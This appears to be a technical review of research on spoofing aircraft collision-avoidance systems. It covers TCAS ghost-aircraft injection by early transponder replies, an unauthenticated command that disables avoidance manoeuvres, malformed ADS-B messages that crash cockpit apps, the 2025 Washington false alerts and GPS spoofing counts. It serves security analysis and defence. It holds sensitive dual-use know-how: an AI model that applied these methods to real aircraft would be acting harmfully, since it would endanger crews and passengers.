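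The Tupolev's crew had some excuse, since BFU found the regulations as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had written in its 1997 training objectives that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions should follow the resolution advisory. In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO make following the advisory compulsory.

The present European rule, which Britain has kept, includes that duty. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* also forbids pilots to manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During that time, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others that its manoeuvre affects.

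Pilots are not supposed to rely on their eyes either. FAA's *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* tells crews to respond despite any contradictory visual cue, and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, wants them to follow the advisory even if they believe they have seen the intruder. This guidance makes sense because a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

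However, the controller's radar screen and the view from the window are the two most obvious ways to find out that an aircraft is a ghost, and the rule requires crews to act before checking either. An attacker can therefore expect crews to obey the first false command.

The rule is still worth having because it protects crews from genuine conflicts every year, whereas deliberate false advisories are rare, if they happen at all. Letting pilots judge each advisory for themselves would bring back the confusion of 2002 to guard against an attack that most of them will never meet.

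### Airline pilots under repeated false alerts

*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), first released as *Safety vs. Security* (2019), describes how 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 faced simulated attacks on TCAS, the ground proximity warning and the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. The pilots were volunteers from online forums and included first officers and captains. The captains had a median of 19 years' commercial flying. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyber attacks on aircraft, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

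Each pilot flew the same half-hour route four times, once for practice and then once under each attack, always in the same order. The simulator ran on two gaming computers. The pilot flew alone, while the experimenter pressed buttons on request and passed on messages from air traffic control. In the TCAS run, the researchers tried to trigger ten alerts with false aircraft that approached from different angles and at different speeds, beginning soon after take-off.

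All but one of the 30 pilots followed the resolution advisories while TCAS was on its full setting, which meant repeated steep climbs and descents. On average, pilots obeyed between four and five commands before switching to the setting that gives only warnings. Those who then put TCAS in standby, where it does nothing, did so after about three more warnings. By the end of the flight, 26 pilots had turned TCAS down or off.

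| TCAS setting at the end | Continued on route | Took extra avoiding action | Returned to departure airport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and commands | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Warnings only | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Standby | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 2 | 30 |

The extra avoidance maneuvers included climbing above the planned cruising altitude and turning away from the false traffic. The number of diversions is uncertain because the paper's results list two and its discussion of costs mentions four. Of the four pilots who kept the full setting, three thought the alerts were false but considered it too risky to turn the commands off. The fourth did not know that the simulator offered a lower setting.

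In the interviews afterwards, 28 pilots said that the attack had made the flight less safe, and 29 reported extra workload and at least some distrust of TCAS. One pilot compared the effect to crying wolf. They worried about other aircraft nearby, injuries to people standing in the cabin and distraction from other tasks. Most had recognised the alerts as false because the intruders moved oddly, air traffic control could not see them, and there were far too many of them. Some pilots said they normally met one resolution advisory a year at most.

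Radar data from real flights support what the pilots said about how often advisories occur. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, counted 1,256 initial advisories in about nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe, or roughly one every 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years.

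The pilots who turned TCAS down had no checklist for spurious alerts, as several of them pointed out. The European rule requires crews to keep resolution advisories switched on unless an abnormal procedure or a limit on the aircraft's performance calls for the lower setting, so it is unclear whether these pilots would have complied. They judged, with some reason, that obeying every command was tiring and possibly dangerous, and that the remaining risk from real traffic was smaller. But an aircraft with TCAS in standby has no TCAS protection against a real intruder, and an attacker can cause this without access to the aircraft's systems.

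The pilots dealt with the other two attacks more easily. On the first approach with a false terrain alarm, ten of the 30 landed anyway, mostly because they were sure of their position and the weather was good. A pilot can check a terrain warning by looking at the ground. Not seeing another aircraft is weaker evidence that a traffic alert is false, because most pilots know how easy it is to miss a real one.

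A single attacker on the ground probably could not produce the sequence of ghost aircraft that these pilots faced, which came from several directions throughout the flight. Smith and colleagues thought that only a state was likely to have the equipment and coverage for it. The fixed transmitter in their ACAS X simulation loses each aircraft soon after it has flown past. If it could trigger only one or two avoidance commands per flight, the average pilot in the study would have obeyed them and left TCAS on. The experiments suggest that an attacker with modest resources can cause a sudden deviation but would need far greater resources to get crews to switch off TCAS.

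The study had other weaknesses. Each pilot flew alone, whereas in a real crew one pilot can fly while the other talks to the controller, and 26 of the 30 pilots felt limited by the simulator. Because they expected a cyber attack, they were probably quicker to suspect TCAS than they would be at work. The researchers think this makes the results a best case, but quicker suspicion could also have led pilots to switch TCAS off sooner. No comparison group faced an ordinary TCAS fault, so the study cannot show whether pilots treat an attack differently from a broken unit. All 30 said they would do the same in a real aircraft, but they told this to the experimenter face to face, which may have influenced their answers.

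### How crews respond to real advisories

Nearly all the pilots in the simulator obeyed, at least at first. In real flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that crews often did not correctly fly the 1,176 initial advisories in their data that lasted at least eight seconds. The proportion depends on how compliance is measured. In *What's Going On Up There?*, a shorter account of the work, Drozdowski and Michalski classed only 38% as followed. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* quotes 58.7% from a 2021 edition of the study, and 33.7% for commands to climb or descend.

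Timing explains part of the gap. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then manoeuvres at the expected rate cannot quite reach the required vertical speed within eight seconds, and compliance with some types of advisory was better after twelve seconds. The radar data also do not show why a crew failed to comply.

These figures matter for the ACAS X simulation, in which the aircraft responded instantly and exactly. With a crew flying by hand, the same ghost aircraft would cause deviations ranging from almost none to excessive. An autopilot that flies the advisory itself comes much closer to the response Smith and colleagues simulated.

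Many airliners already have an autopilot that flies TCAS commands, called resolution advisories (RAs), while the crew monitors and can take over at any time. Airbus (2023) says it developed its version because crews had reacted inconsistently to alerts. Every A350 and A380 has the function, but only slightly more than 30% of the A320 family and A330s in service had it activated when Airbus reviewed the fleet. In an analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews left the autopilot on for 91% of RAs. The European air traffic research programme's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* (SESAR) proposes extending automatic response to all aircraft with TCAS, because pilots' responses often differ from those the system is designed for.

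An automatic avoidance system responds to false aircraft as it does to real ones. Lomas (2020), in *DEF CON 28*, showed this with an A320 simulator at the security company Pen Test Partners. The simulated aircraft was flying level at about 5,000 feet when a wall of false traffic appeared ahead. The pilot deliberately did nothing. The aircraft descended by itself, let the false traffic pass overhead and climbed back. The false aircraft were placed directly in the simulator, so the demonstration does not show how easily an attacker could introduce them. Lomas expected the timing of replies to make that difficult.

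### With no pilot on board

Large drones and air taxis without a pilot may have to rely on the automatic response alone. This changes little for a single false alert, since an airliner's crew is supposed to obey it anyway. The automatic response may even reduce the harm, because the Airbus function aims for a vertical speed just inside the permitted range and changes it gently. This lowers the risk of injuries and of triggering alerts on other aircraft, both of which worried the pilots in the simulator.

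Unlike pilots, software is not startled or tired by repeated false alerts, and it does not switch itself off to reduce its workload. It would still be working if a real intruder arrived after nine false ones. By then, 26 of the 30 pilots would have had no avoidance commands to follow, and 11 would have had no warning either.

However, the pilots were right that the ghost aircraft were not real. They inferred this from how rare advisories normally are, what the controller could see, and how real aircraft fly, none of which the avoidance logic uses. Software without a similar check would keep following false commands, however many it received. An attacker could make an aircraft running such software climb and descend for as long as it stayed within range, which would drain the reserves of a battery-powered drone.

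Designers could program the system to detect suspicious intruders, but they would have to decide in advance how it should respond. Smith and colleagues suggest looking for intruders that move in ways no aircraft would, such as those whose positions clustered above their simulated transmitter. They advise flagging these intruders to the crew rather than discarding them, since unusual data may still come from a real aircraft, but this only works if there is a crew.

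If an avoidance system ignored suspicious intruders, an attacker could hide a real aircraft by sending implausible data under its address. A rule that turned avoidance off after a certain number of alerts would be worse, because it would copy what the pilots did and make it predictable. A more cautious design could keep responding to doubtful intruders, but with mild manoeuvres where possible, or leave the area.

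When an attack creates ghost aircraft, the stronger case is for a system that keeps following advisories, because the FAA's severity classes treat a missing advisory as more severe than a false one and unnecessary manoeuvres usually leave time to recover. This case is weaker close to the ground or in dense drone traffic, where the manoeuvre itself may be dangerous. A pilot may refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, but an automatic system can do so only if it has data about the terrain and the other traffic. When an attack hides a real aircraft, a pilot on board has the advantage because they might still see it through the window, whereas software that depends on transponder replies would miss it. Learned avoidance policies are also vulnerable because small changes in the input can change a neural network's decision.

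Many uncrewed aircraft will have a remote pilot, but neither experiment included one. Remote pilots can also ask a controller whether the traffic is real, and they are not in danger themselves. But they cannot look out of a window, their picture of the traffic may come from the same corrupted data, and every check takes time over the command link. If the system lets them turn avoidance down, they could make the same choice as the 26 pilots with less information.

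## Laboratory attacks on real avionics

The simulations left out what had been the hardest step, getting a real TCAS unit to accept a false reply. Earlier attempts had failed because of the distance check. In 2024, Longo and colleagues got certified equipment to accept false replies in a shielded laboratory. They also found a much simpler way to switch off the unit's commands to manoeuvre.

### Replies that came too late

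Timothy Graziano at Virginia Tech made the most direct earlier attempt, testing an operational TCAS unit with a software-defined radio, a radio whose signals a computer generates and decodes. According to Longo and colleagues, Graziano's fastest replies took about 606 milliseconds and placed the ghost about 908 km away. These figures are inconsistent, because a radio signal covers 908 km and back in about 6 milliseconds. A delay of 606 milliseconds would put the ghost some 90,000 km away. TCAS would ignore it at either distance. Berges and colleagues avoided the problem of slow replies because their simplified model set no limit on reply time.

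Software caused most of the delay. The usual programs for these radios collect data in batches, which lets them handle more data but delays each reply. Longo and colleagues used a radio and computer much like their predecessors', costing around $10,000, but wrote almost 18,000 lines of their own code to make replies faster. Adjusting the computer's settings then cut the average reply time by another 45 microseconds. They have not released the code because they think releasing it would do more harm than good.

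### A ghost on a certified unit

The target was a Garmin TCAS II unit with its control panel, cockpit display and audio, all of which had valid airworthiness certificates. A simulator supplied altitude and speed readings so the unit behaved as if in flight. The antennas stood inside a metal enclosure that kept the signals from escaping. A camera filmed the cockpit display, and image-recognition software read the ghost aircraft's position from the video.

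The new program could answer reliably after 100 microseconds instead of the standard 128, and the 28 it saves limit how much nearer the ghost can appear:

D_A − D ≤ (c/2)(128 µs − 100 µs) ≈ 4.2 km

Here D_A is the transmitter's real distance from the aircraft and D is the ghost's apparent distance. A transmitter 4 km away could make the ghost appear at any distance, but from 10 km away it could bring the ghost no closer than 5.8 km. Faster computers would extend this reach, up to a theoretical limit of 19.2 km if the reply took no time.

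| Test | Measured with | Amount of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies sent 28 µs early | Separate radio | 10,000 replies | Nearly all on time |
| Ghost approaching from 22 km at 100 knots | Certified TCAS unit | 25 runs, 217 minutes in all | Median distance error about 125 m |
| Distance at which the approaching ghost triggered advisories | Certified TCAS unit | 25 runs | Warning at about 1,500 m, command at about 800 m |
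| Stationary ghost just close enough for a command | Certified TCAS unit | 200 runs | Warning within 10 s, command within 20 s |

An error of 125 m makes little difference when TCAS issues its command with the ghost 800 m away. At 100 knots, the ghost would cover that distance in about 16 seconds, close to the 15-second limit that TCAS applies at heights between 1,000 and 2,350 feet. The unit therefore seems to have treated the ghost much as it would a real aircraft.

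However, no single test demonstrated the 4.2 km reach. Inside the enclosure the transmitter was right next to the TCAS antennas, so every ghost on the display appeared at least as far away as the transmitter. The researchers measured the early replies with a separate radio and calculated the reach from them. The calculation is convincing because TCAS cannot distinguish an early reply from one sent by a nearer aircraft.

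Longo and colleagues also estimate an attacker's chance of success. An aircraft cruising at 950 km/h covers 4.2 km in about 16 seconds, by which time roughly 80% of the stationary ghosts had triggered a command in the laboratory. This example does not fit a transmitter on the ground, because airliners cruise at about twice that distance above the ground or more and would be out of reach. They fly more slowly at lower altitudes, so an attack would have longer to work. The 80% figure therefore describes the laboratory unit and is not a forecast for real flights.

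The attacker in this test had more control than in the ACAS X simulation, where the ghost always appeared at the transmitter's own distance. By choosing the ghost's altitude as well as its distance, an attacker can in some situations determine which command TCAS gives, such as levelling off during a climb. Longo and colleagues also created a ghost that appeared to carry TCAS. Two TCAS units settle conflicting choices by a fixed rule, and the researchers used that rule to make the real unit command a climb. The outcome is less predictable in other encounters, and the attacker can only trigger commands that TCAS would give to avoid a real aircraft.

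### Switching off the commands to manoeuvre

Ground stations can lower the unit's sensitivity setting with an unauthenticated radio instruction, and an attack that exploits this needs no precise timing. When Longo and colleagues imitated a ground station, the unit every time switched to warnings only as soon as it received the message.

The cockpit display showed the change, so an attentive crew could notice it, but they could not tell whether the instruction was genuine. According to the standard, the setting lapses after four minutes unless another instruction arrives. Longo and colleagues think one attacker could affect many aircraft at once and probably go undetected, because the attack takes so few messages.

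The attack does not move the aircraft, so it can lead to a collision only if a real conflict arises while the commands are off. At the European average of one resolution advisory per 7,200 flight hours, a four-minute gap on one aircraft has about one chance in 108,000 of coinciding with an advisory. The chance is higher around busy airports and grows with the number of aircraft affected and the duration of the attack.

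### What the shielded room left out

No other device was using the same frequencies during these tests. Near a real airport, ground radars and the TCAS units of other aircraft constantly interrogate transponders, and an attacker's receiver would have to pick out the interrogations sent by the target aircraft. The false replies would also need enough power to register at the aircraft's antenna, which was easy to achieve inside the enclosure.

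An attacker also has to know where the target is, because a 500 m error in the estimated distance between transmitter and target moves the ghost by 500 m. In the laboratory that distance was practically zero and never changed, so the median error of 125 m does not include the error from tracking an aircraft in flight. A moving transmitter would add further error.

These obstacles are less fundamental than the reply time seemed to be. Radio engineers routinely deal with weak signals and crowded frequencies, and most airliners broadcast their position. Still, nobody has shown how well the attack works when these problems occur together, and a legal open-air test would be hard to arrange. The researchers also tested only one manufacturer's unit, although the weakness is in the standard that every unit follows.

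### The same trick with an older transponder

In *Unknown Target* (2026), Longo, Ratto and colleagues looked for an explanation of a series of collision alerts near Washington in March 2025. They tested whether a transmitter could also defeat the distance check by imitating the replies of older Mode A/C transponders.

The older format leaves much less time, because a genuine transponder answers only 3 microseconds after the query ends. A radio and computer like those used in 2024 could answer 90% of queries only after about 52 microseconds, which would make a ghost aircraft appear nearly 8 km farther away than intended. The researchers therefore programmed the task into a chip, on a platform that cost about $25,000.

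The attack exploits the time an older type of query takes to arrive. A genuine transponder waits for the end of the query, but the attacker's device can identify the query before it is complete and begins its reply early. Across 3,022 altitude queries, the device appeared on average 1,926 m nearer than it was, with results between 1,889 and 1,973 m. It answered every altitude query and correctly ignored more than 3,000 queries for an identity code. An even earlier reply could in theory make the device appear over 3.5 km nearer, but it would also make a second false aircraft appear.

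The researchers also checked the device with a certified transponder tester, which read the false altitude correctly. The device passed on everything except transmitted power, which was low because it had no amplifier. But it was not sending early replies during this check, so only the bench test shows that a transmitter can send them in the older format. It is reasonable to infer that TCAS would track the resulting ghost, because TCAS calculates distance from these replies in the same way, but neither test included a TCAS unit.

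The Mode C attack has less than half the range of the Mode S attack and cannot single out one aircraft. However, Mode C signals are simpler, and the attack program used less than 5% of the chip's logic. Longo and colleagues expect that a much cheaper chip would be enough.

### The official advisory and the manufacturers' replies

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory on the 2024 attacks, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. It applies to every version of TCAS II up to 7.1, the current standard. Operators can eliminate the weakness in the sensitivity setting by moving to ACAS X or fitting a transponder that meets the newer DO-181F standard. CISA lists no mitigation for ghost aircraft.

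Replacing TCAS II with ACAS X works because the new system does not use the sensitivity setting in its calculations. The ghost problem remains, however, because the ACAS X software also reacted to false aircraft when Smith and colleagues simulated them. For an airline keeping TCAS II, the newer transponder is the more practical fix.

CISA judged both weaknesses unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory, because an attack requires "very specific conditions". It had received no reports of exploitation. It also described the weaknesses as not exploitable remotely, which means only that an attacker has to be within radio range and cannot attack over the internet.

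The advisory is less consistent about difficulty. Its text describes both weaknesses as having "high attack complexity", but its scoring rates the complexity of the sensitivity attack as low. That attack also has the higher severity score, 8.2 out of 10 compared with 6.1 for ghost aircraft. Longo and colleagues agree with the low complexity rating and think an attacker with limited skills could carry out the sensitivity attack. If the attack is unlikely, a better explanation than difficulty is that it achieves little without a real conflict between aircraft.

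The judgement about ghosts is better supported, given the timing, power and tracking that ghosts require. Longo and colleagues nevertheless dispute it in their 2026 paper, arguing that the Washington alerts are consistent with a deliberate attack. They briefed CISA before publication and reported that the agency was updating its advisory.

The manufacturers that answered the researchers in 2024 accepted the findings but planned no changes, because the attacks affect any system that follows the standard. Garmin said the problem did not depend on the vendor. Airbus already knew about the sensitivity attack and had notified its contacts. The TCAS division of the Italian company Leonardo held a meeting about the attacks, and the researchers were arranging to test its systems. Boeing, Thales, Pilatus Aircraft and the FAA had not acknowledged the findings when the paper appeared in August 2024,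 although CISA had consulted the FAA by the time of its advisory.

The manufacturers are right that they did not create the weakness, but their answer leaves any correction to standards bodies. The researchers expect no changes to TCAS. They argue that individual aircraft could add checks on a signal's angle and frequency without waiting for the rest of the fleet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency told the researchers that it would take their findings into account in future decisions.

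### Cockpit apps that fail under false messages

An attacker who targets only ADS-B does not have to defeat a distance check, so researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland concentrated on how receivers and their software handle bad data. In *Cybersecurity attacks on software logic and error handling within ADS-B implementations*, Khandker, Turtiainen and colleagues (2022) attacked these systems over a radio link. Their companion paper, *On the (In)Security of 1090ES and UAT978 Mobile Cockpit Information Systems* (2022), examined whether portable cockpit systems stay available under attack.

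In a portable system, a small receiver passes traffic data to an app on the pilot's tablet. *Towards a Unified Cybersecurity Testing Lab for Satellite, Aerospace, Avionics, Maritime, Drone* (2023) summarises the group's results from twelve attacks, five of them new. The researchers could add false aircraft, make real ones disappear and alter their paths. They also sent messages with logically impossible contents and exploited how receivers handle transmission errors.

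The group tested an attack on availability against combinations of six portable receivers and 21 apps. The attack disrupted about 63% of the 44 set-ups that used the main ADS-B frequency and about 37% of the 24 that used a second frequency, which light aircraft use in the United States.

The researchers also sent malformed messages in GDL 90, a common format for the link between receiver and app, and nine of 16 set-ups crashed, froze or behaved abnormally. A crash is obvious to the pilot, but a freeze may be worse if the app continues to show old traffic positions as current.

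These percentages count combinations of products, so one faulty app can add several failures to the total by failing with several receivers. The same caution applies to the total of more than 40 vulnerabilities in over 120 set-ups in Engage's *Proof of concept practical flexible affordable pentesting platform for ATM avionics cybersecurity*, a report from the European project behind these tests. The results provide little evidence about certified TCAS equipment, because tablet apps do not have to meet the same requirements. The apps also do not command manoeuvres, so a pilot who loses one can still look outside and listen to the radio.

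### Little testing of drone receivers

A drone that relies on ADS-B to find crewed aircraft has no such fallback if its receiver or software fails. Comparable tests of drone avoidance equipment are hard to find in the public literature. In *Ghost injection attack on automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast equipped drones*, Haddad, Orye and Maennel (2021) studied drone operators when a false aircraft appeared nearby. They repeated the attack three times and recorded the participants' flying, their brain activity and whether they landed the drone early.

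The Estonian participants, who made up about 40% of the total, obeyed the false message and landed, whereas participants from other countries behaved quite differently. This suggests that an operator's training or habits may matter as much as the signal, though a single experiment with one type of attack cannot separate their effects from that of nationality. An automatic system would respond as programmed, and to test one, researchers would have to check whether it keeps tracking real aircraft while receiving false or malformed messages. So many of the cockpit apps failed that drone makers should not assume their own software would pass.

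## False traffic and false positions recorded in flight

On the morning of 1 March 2025, crews landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport began receiving TCAS commands to descend to avoid an aircraft that nobody could see. The alerts lasted three hours. A month earlier, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided over the Potomac beside the same airport. Few cases of false traffic in service are documented in such detail, but officials and researchers still give different accounts of the cause.

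### Three hours of alerts at Washington National

Longo and colleagues reconstructed the morning from public recordings of the radio traffic between crews and controllers, and from public records of the messages that an aircraft broadcasts while its TCAS is commanding a manoeuvre. Ground receivers pick up these messages and tracking websites store them. If the intruder has a Mode S transponder, the message identifies it only by its address. If it has an older Mode A/C transponder, the message gives its altitude, distance and bearing instead. All 110 messages from that morning described an intruder of the older type, so together they give a fairly full description of the ghost.

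The first alert came at 06:09 local time and the last at 09:10. Eight aircraft received resolution advisories, and three of them broke off their landings. Two others received only traffic advisories. One crew told the tower that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025).

In the Reuters report *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, Shepardson (2025) counted at least a dozen flights. The count of ten aircraft is a minimum, because aircraft do not broadcast traffic advisories and crews need not report them.

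The ghost's altitude was 2,300 feet in 106 of the 110 messages. The other four, all from one aircraft, gave 2,500 feet, probably because of an undetected transmission error. These altitudes assume standard air pressure, but the crews had set their altimeters to the local pressure, which would have put the ghost at about 1,950 feet. Crews who mentioned their own altitude said they were at about 1,200 feet, and one pilot said that the target was 600 feet above. TCAS therefore commanded aircraft to descend when they were not far above the height at which it stops giving commands, about 1,000 feet.

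All 100 messages with a valid distance placed the ghost aircraft within one nautical mile, at a median of 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres), and mostly ahead and to the left. The tower had nothing on radar. No crew saw another aircraft, although at least two flights had clearance for a visual approach, which requires visibility of three miles.

### Why a fault or a real aircraft is unlikely

An onboard fault would have had to affect eight aircraft in the same way. Bombardier and Embraer built them between 2004 and 2021, and all eight tracked an intruder with the same kind of transponder on the same stretch of the approach. In *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, an analysis by the satellite tracking company Aireon, Hoag and Sirigu note that the area normally has fewer than three resolution advisories a month.

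TCAS can also track its own aircraft as an intruder, as the FAA has warned crews. Such a false track would show the aircraft's own altitude, which falls during an approach. Hoag and Sirigu ruled this out because the intruder stayed at 2,300 feet regardless of the altitude of the aircraft reporting it.

These arguments rule out a fault in the aircraft but not one in a transmitter on the ground. An ordinary transponder left running in a workshop could report a constant altitude for hours. Longo and colleagues tested this idea by drawing a circle around each aircraft with a radius equal to the distance its TCAS had measured. If the replies had come from an ordinary transponder in a fixed place, the circles would have met at one point, but they did not. Taken at face value, the distances mean that the intruder moved along with each aircraft in turn.

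A real aircraft doing that would have been within a mile of several crews in good visibility. A small drone might have gone unseen, but it would have had to fly at about 80 metres per second, hold its altitude almost perfectly for three hours and carry a transponder, which drones rarely do. Longo and colleagues concluded that the most likely source was a stationary transmitter whose replies made it seem closer than it was. Their bench test had shown that a device on the ground can do this with the older reply format.

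This conclusion rests on elimination and on only seven usable circles, because the eighth aircraft reported a fault in its distance estimate. Hoag and Sirigu were more cautious, writing that the intruder might have been airborne or a ground transmitter used for testing or spoofing. However, a ground transmitter explains the constant altitude, the missing radar return and the empty sky, none of which a real aircraft explains.

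### Competing accounts of the transmitter

The first official explanation came at a Senate hearing on 27 March 2025, when Commerce Committee chair Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by improperly testing counter-drone technology. According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* (2025), Cruz added that the Navy had used the same frequency band as TCAS despite an earlier FAA warning. The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account.

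A Secret Service spokesperson told FLYING that the agency "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day. A Navy official told New York magazine that the Navy was not involved (*Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?*, 2025).

In a letter of 14 April, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on the House transportation and homeland security committees, gave more detail (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Citing an FAA briefing, they wrote that a radio spectrum analysis had traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the equipment for certain frequencies and with filters to protect neighbouring bands. By their account, the Secret Service operated it outside those limits without notifying the FAA. The Department of Homeland Security had opened an internal investigation.

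The Secret Service denied testing a drone system on 1 March, while the FAA found that a counter-drone system had been activated, which need not have been a test. Both statements may be literally true. Larsen and Thompson asked the two departments whether the equipment was on for a test or in response to a threat.

In May, an unnamed government source told New York magazine that the Secret Service had been testing equipment at the Naval Observatory, where the vice-president lives, without coordinating with anyone. The Secret Service answered that it was still reviewing the event to "ensure our systems do not interfere" with air traffic. The magazine took this as confirmation, although the Secret Service admitted nothing about 1 March in the statement.

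Longo and colleagues reached a compatible location by a different method, using the aircraft's own broadcasts. They estimated that the transmitter was most likely about 890 metres from the centre of the restricted airspace around the Observatory. The distances do not match exactly. New York magazine puts the Observatory nearly two miles (about 3 km) from the affected part of the approach. A device there that could appear 1.9 km closer than it was, as the bench device could, would still have seemed about 1.1 km away, three times the median distance that the aircraft recorded. The magazine's figure may be rough, or the real equipment may have replied earlier than the bench device.

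Cruz's explanation also has a technical gap. Interference on a shared frequency would be expected to drown out replies or corrupt them at random, and it is hard to see how it could produce well-formed replies with the same altitude for three hours. Ryan Gerdes, who worked on the ghost generator with Berges, told New York magazine that counter-drone equipment has no reason to imitate traffic, since drones do not carry TCAS. Longo and colleagues, however, suggest that a system could imitate traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area.

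| Account | Who supports it | Evidence for it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference from counter-drone equipment | FAA, Cruz, Larsen and Thompson | FAA spectrum analysis, and the FAA's statement that it corrected the source | How interference produced a steady altitude |
| No drone-system testing that day | Secret Service | Its own statement | Why the FAA traced the signals to its equipment |
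| Government equipment that creates false traffic by design | Longo and colleagues, as a possibility | Constant altitude, distances that do not fit a fixed point | Why such a system would affect airliners on an approved approach |
| Hostile attack | Longo and colleagues, as a possibility | The same signals | Why the FAA traced them to the Secret Service |

### False signals and hostile intent

Longo and colleagues describe the events as compelling evidence that a cyber-attack on TCAS has already taken place in flight. If "attack" implies an enemy, this wording is stronger than their analysis supports. They showed that the signals match a technique for injecting false aircraft, but the signals could have come from a criminal, a foreign state or an authorised government system. They acknowledge that "detection alone does not constitute attribution", and mention that a state could place a transmitter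 near a sensitive site to throw suspicion on the American government.

The replies were almost certainly false. The claim that they came from Secret Service equipment is well supported but depends on an FAA analysis that the public knows only from a hearing and a letter. None of the accounts offers evidence that anyone wanted to harm the aircraft, and Cruz used the word "inadvertently".

If the source was authorised equipment, the remedy is better coordination and better filters, and the FAA says it has dealt with that source. Coordination would not stop a hostile sender. Either way, the incident weakens CISA's January 2025 judgement that somebody was unlikely to trigger such alerts outside a laboratory, because the aircraft responded in the same way whatever the sender intended.

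Longo and colleagues noted that neither the FAA nor the NTSB had published an explanation when they wrote their paper, and neither appears to have issued a full report by late 2026. *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026), a Reuters article on another counter-drone test, repeated the positions of the year before. The FAA maintained that it had found and corrected the source.

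The 1 March alerts near Washington may not have been the only case. New York magazine reports that in December 2024 crews landing at New York's JFK airport received resolution advisories with no traffic in sight, and that more alerts occurred near Washington five days after the first. Neither event has a public reconstruction comparable to the one for 1 March.

The alerts also affected crews' behavior. Longo told the magazine that one crew had ignored a resolution advisory. In the simulator study, most airline pilots turned TCAS to a lower setting only after repeated false commands. At Washington each crew encountered the ghost only briefly, but crews could hear one another's reports on the radio, so a pilot might distrust TCAS before receiving any false commands.

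### Spoofed satellite positions

False satellite navigation signals are far more common in airline service than false transponder replies. They usually come from military forces that jam or spoof GPS to stop drones and missiles, and airliners within range receive the same signals.

Trackers can count the affected flights because aircraft report the quality of their position in ADS-B broadcasts. If many aircraft in one area suddenly report poor accuracy, or their positions jump, interference is the likely cause. Aireon's *Observations of trends in GPS anomalies affecting aviation* (2025) describes how the company finds jamming and spoofing in the billions of messages its satellites receive each day, and reports that both have become more frequent and severe. The method covers only aircraft that transmit ADS-B within range of a receiver.

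Benoit Figuet, founder of the tracking site GPSwise, told CNN that interference affects around 900 flights a day (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). Most of them fly near the Middle East, the Black Sea and the Baltic, and GPSwise has also found clusters on the India-Pakistan border, around Korea and in Myanmar.

Other counts differ widely. The table's counts from OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Telegraph* article, cover the same date in four successive years. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) quotes the two older totals.

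| Unit counted | Period | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights with GPS interference | Per day, April 2026 | About 900 | Hunt, from GPSwise |
| Spoofed flights | 1 August 2023 | 27 | OBOZ.UA |
| Spoofed flights | 1 August 2024 | 1,394 | OBOZ.UA |
| Spoofed flights | 1 August 2025 | 806 | OBOZ.UA |
| Spoofed flights | 1 August 2026 | 1,444 | OBOZ.UA |
| Spoofed flights | One month | About 41,000 | EconoTimes, from an industry working group |
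| Interference events recorded by ICAO | January 2023 to September 2024 | 36,253 | EconoTimes |
| Reports to the Finnish authority | 2025 | 1,704 | Hunt |
| Reports to the Finnish authority | January and February 2026 | 421 | Hunt |

The working group's total comes to nearly 1,400 flights a day, and ICAO's to about 57 events a day. The totals probably differ because of what each group counted, since one event can affect many flights and some records depend on crews filing a report. The August figures show a large increase since 2023, but not much about the trend since then, because a single day can be unusually quiet or busy depending on the fighting nearby.

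### What a false position does to the traffic picture

Pilots notice spoofing mostly through other systems. Hunt describes cockpit maps that place the aircraft miles from its real path, clocks that change and terrain warnings at safe altitudes. One pilot said crews sometimes switch off the terrain warning to silence it. Boeing now collects such symptoms with onboard software that logs each one and where the aircraft was when it occurred (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*).

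The effect on traffic data is less visible to the affected crew because their aircraft broadcasts the false position to others. OBOZ.UA mentions an extreme case in which an aircraft over Poland appeared to be in Lima, more than 11,000 km away. A receiver in Poland could easily reject that position because no broadcast from Peru could reach it. Most false positions are nearby, though, which makes them harder to recognise.

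A single spoofing transmitter usually gives the same false position to every receiver it captures. If two aircraft 10 km apart both accept a false position over an airport, both broadcast that airport as their location. A drone that relies on their broadcasts and knows its own correct position would not detect either aircraft at its true location. If the drone accepts the false signals too, it would calculate that both aircraft are almost exactly where it is. Depending on its logic, it might manoeuvre unnecessarily or discard both as errors.

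An airliner's TCAS checks a broadcast position by interrogation before acting on it. Spoofing can therefore put an intruder in the wrong place on a display that uses ADS-B, but should not by itself trigger a TCAS command. The Washington ghost triggered commands because it answered interrogations.

### False tracks on the air and on tracking websites

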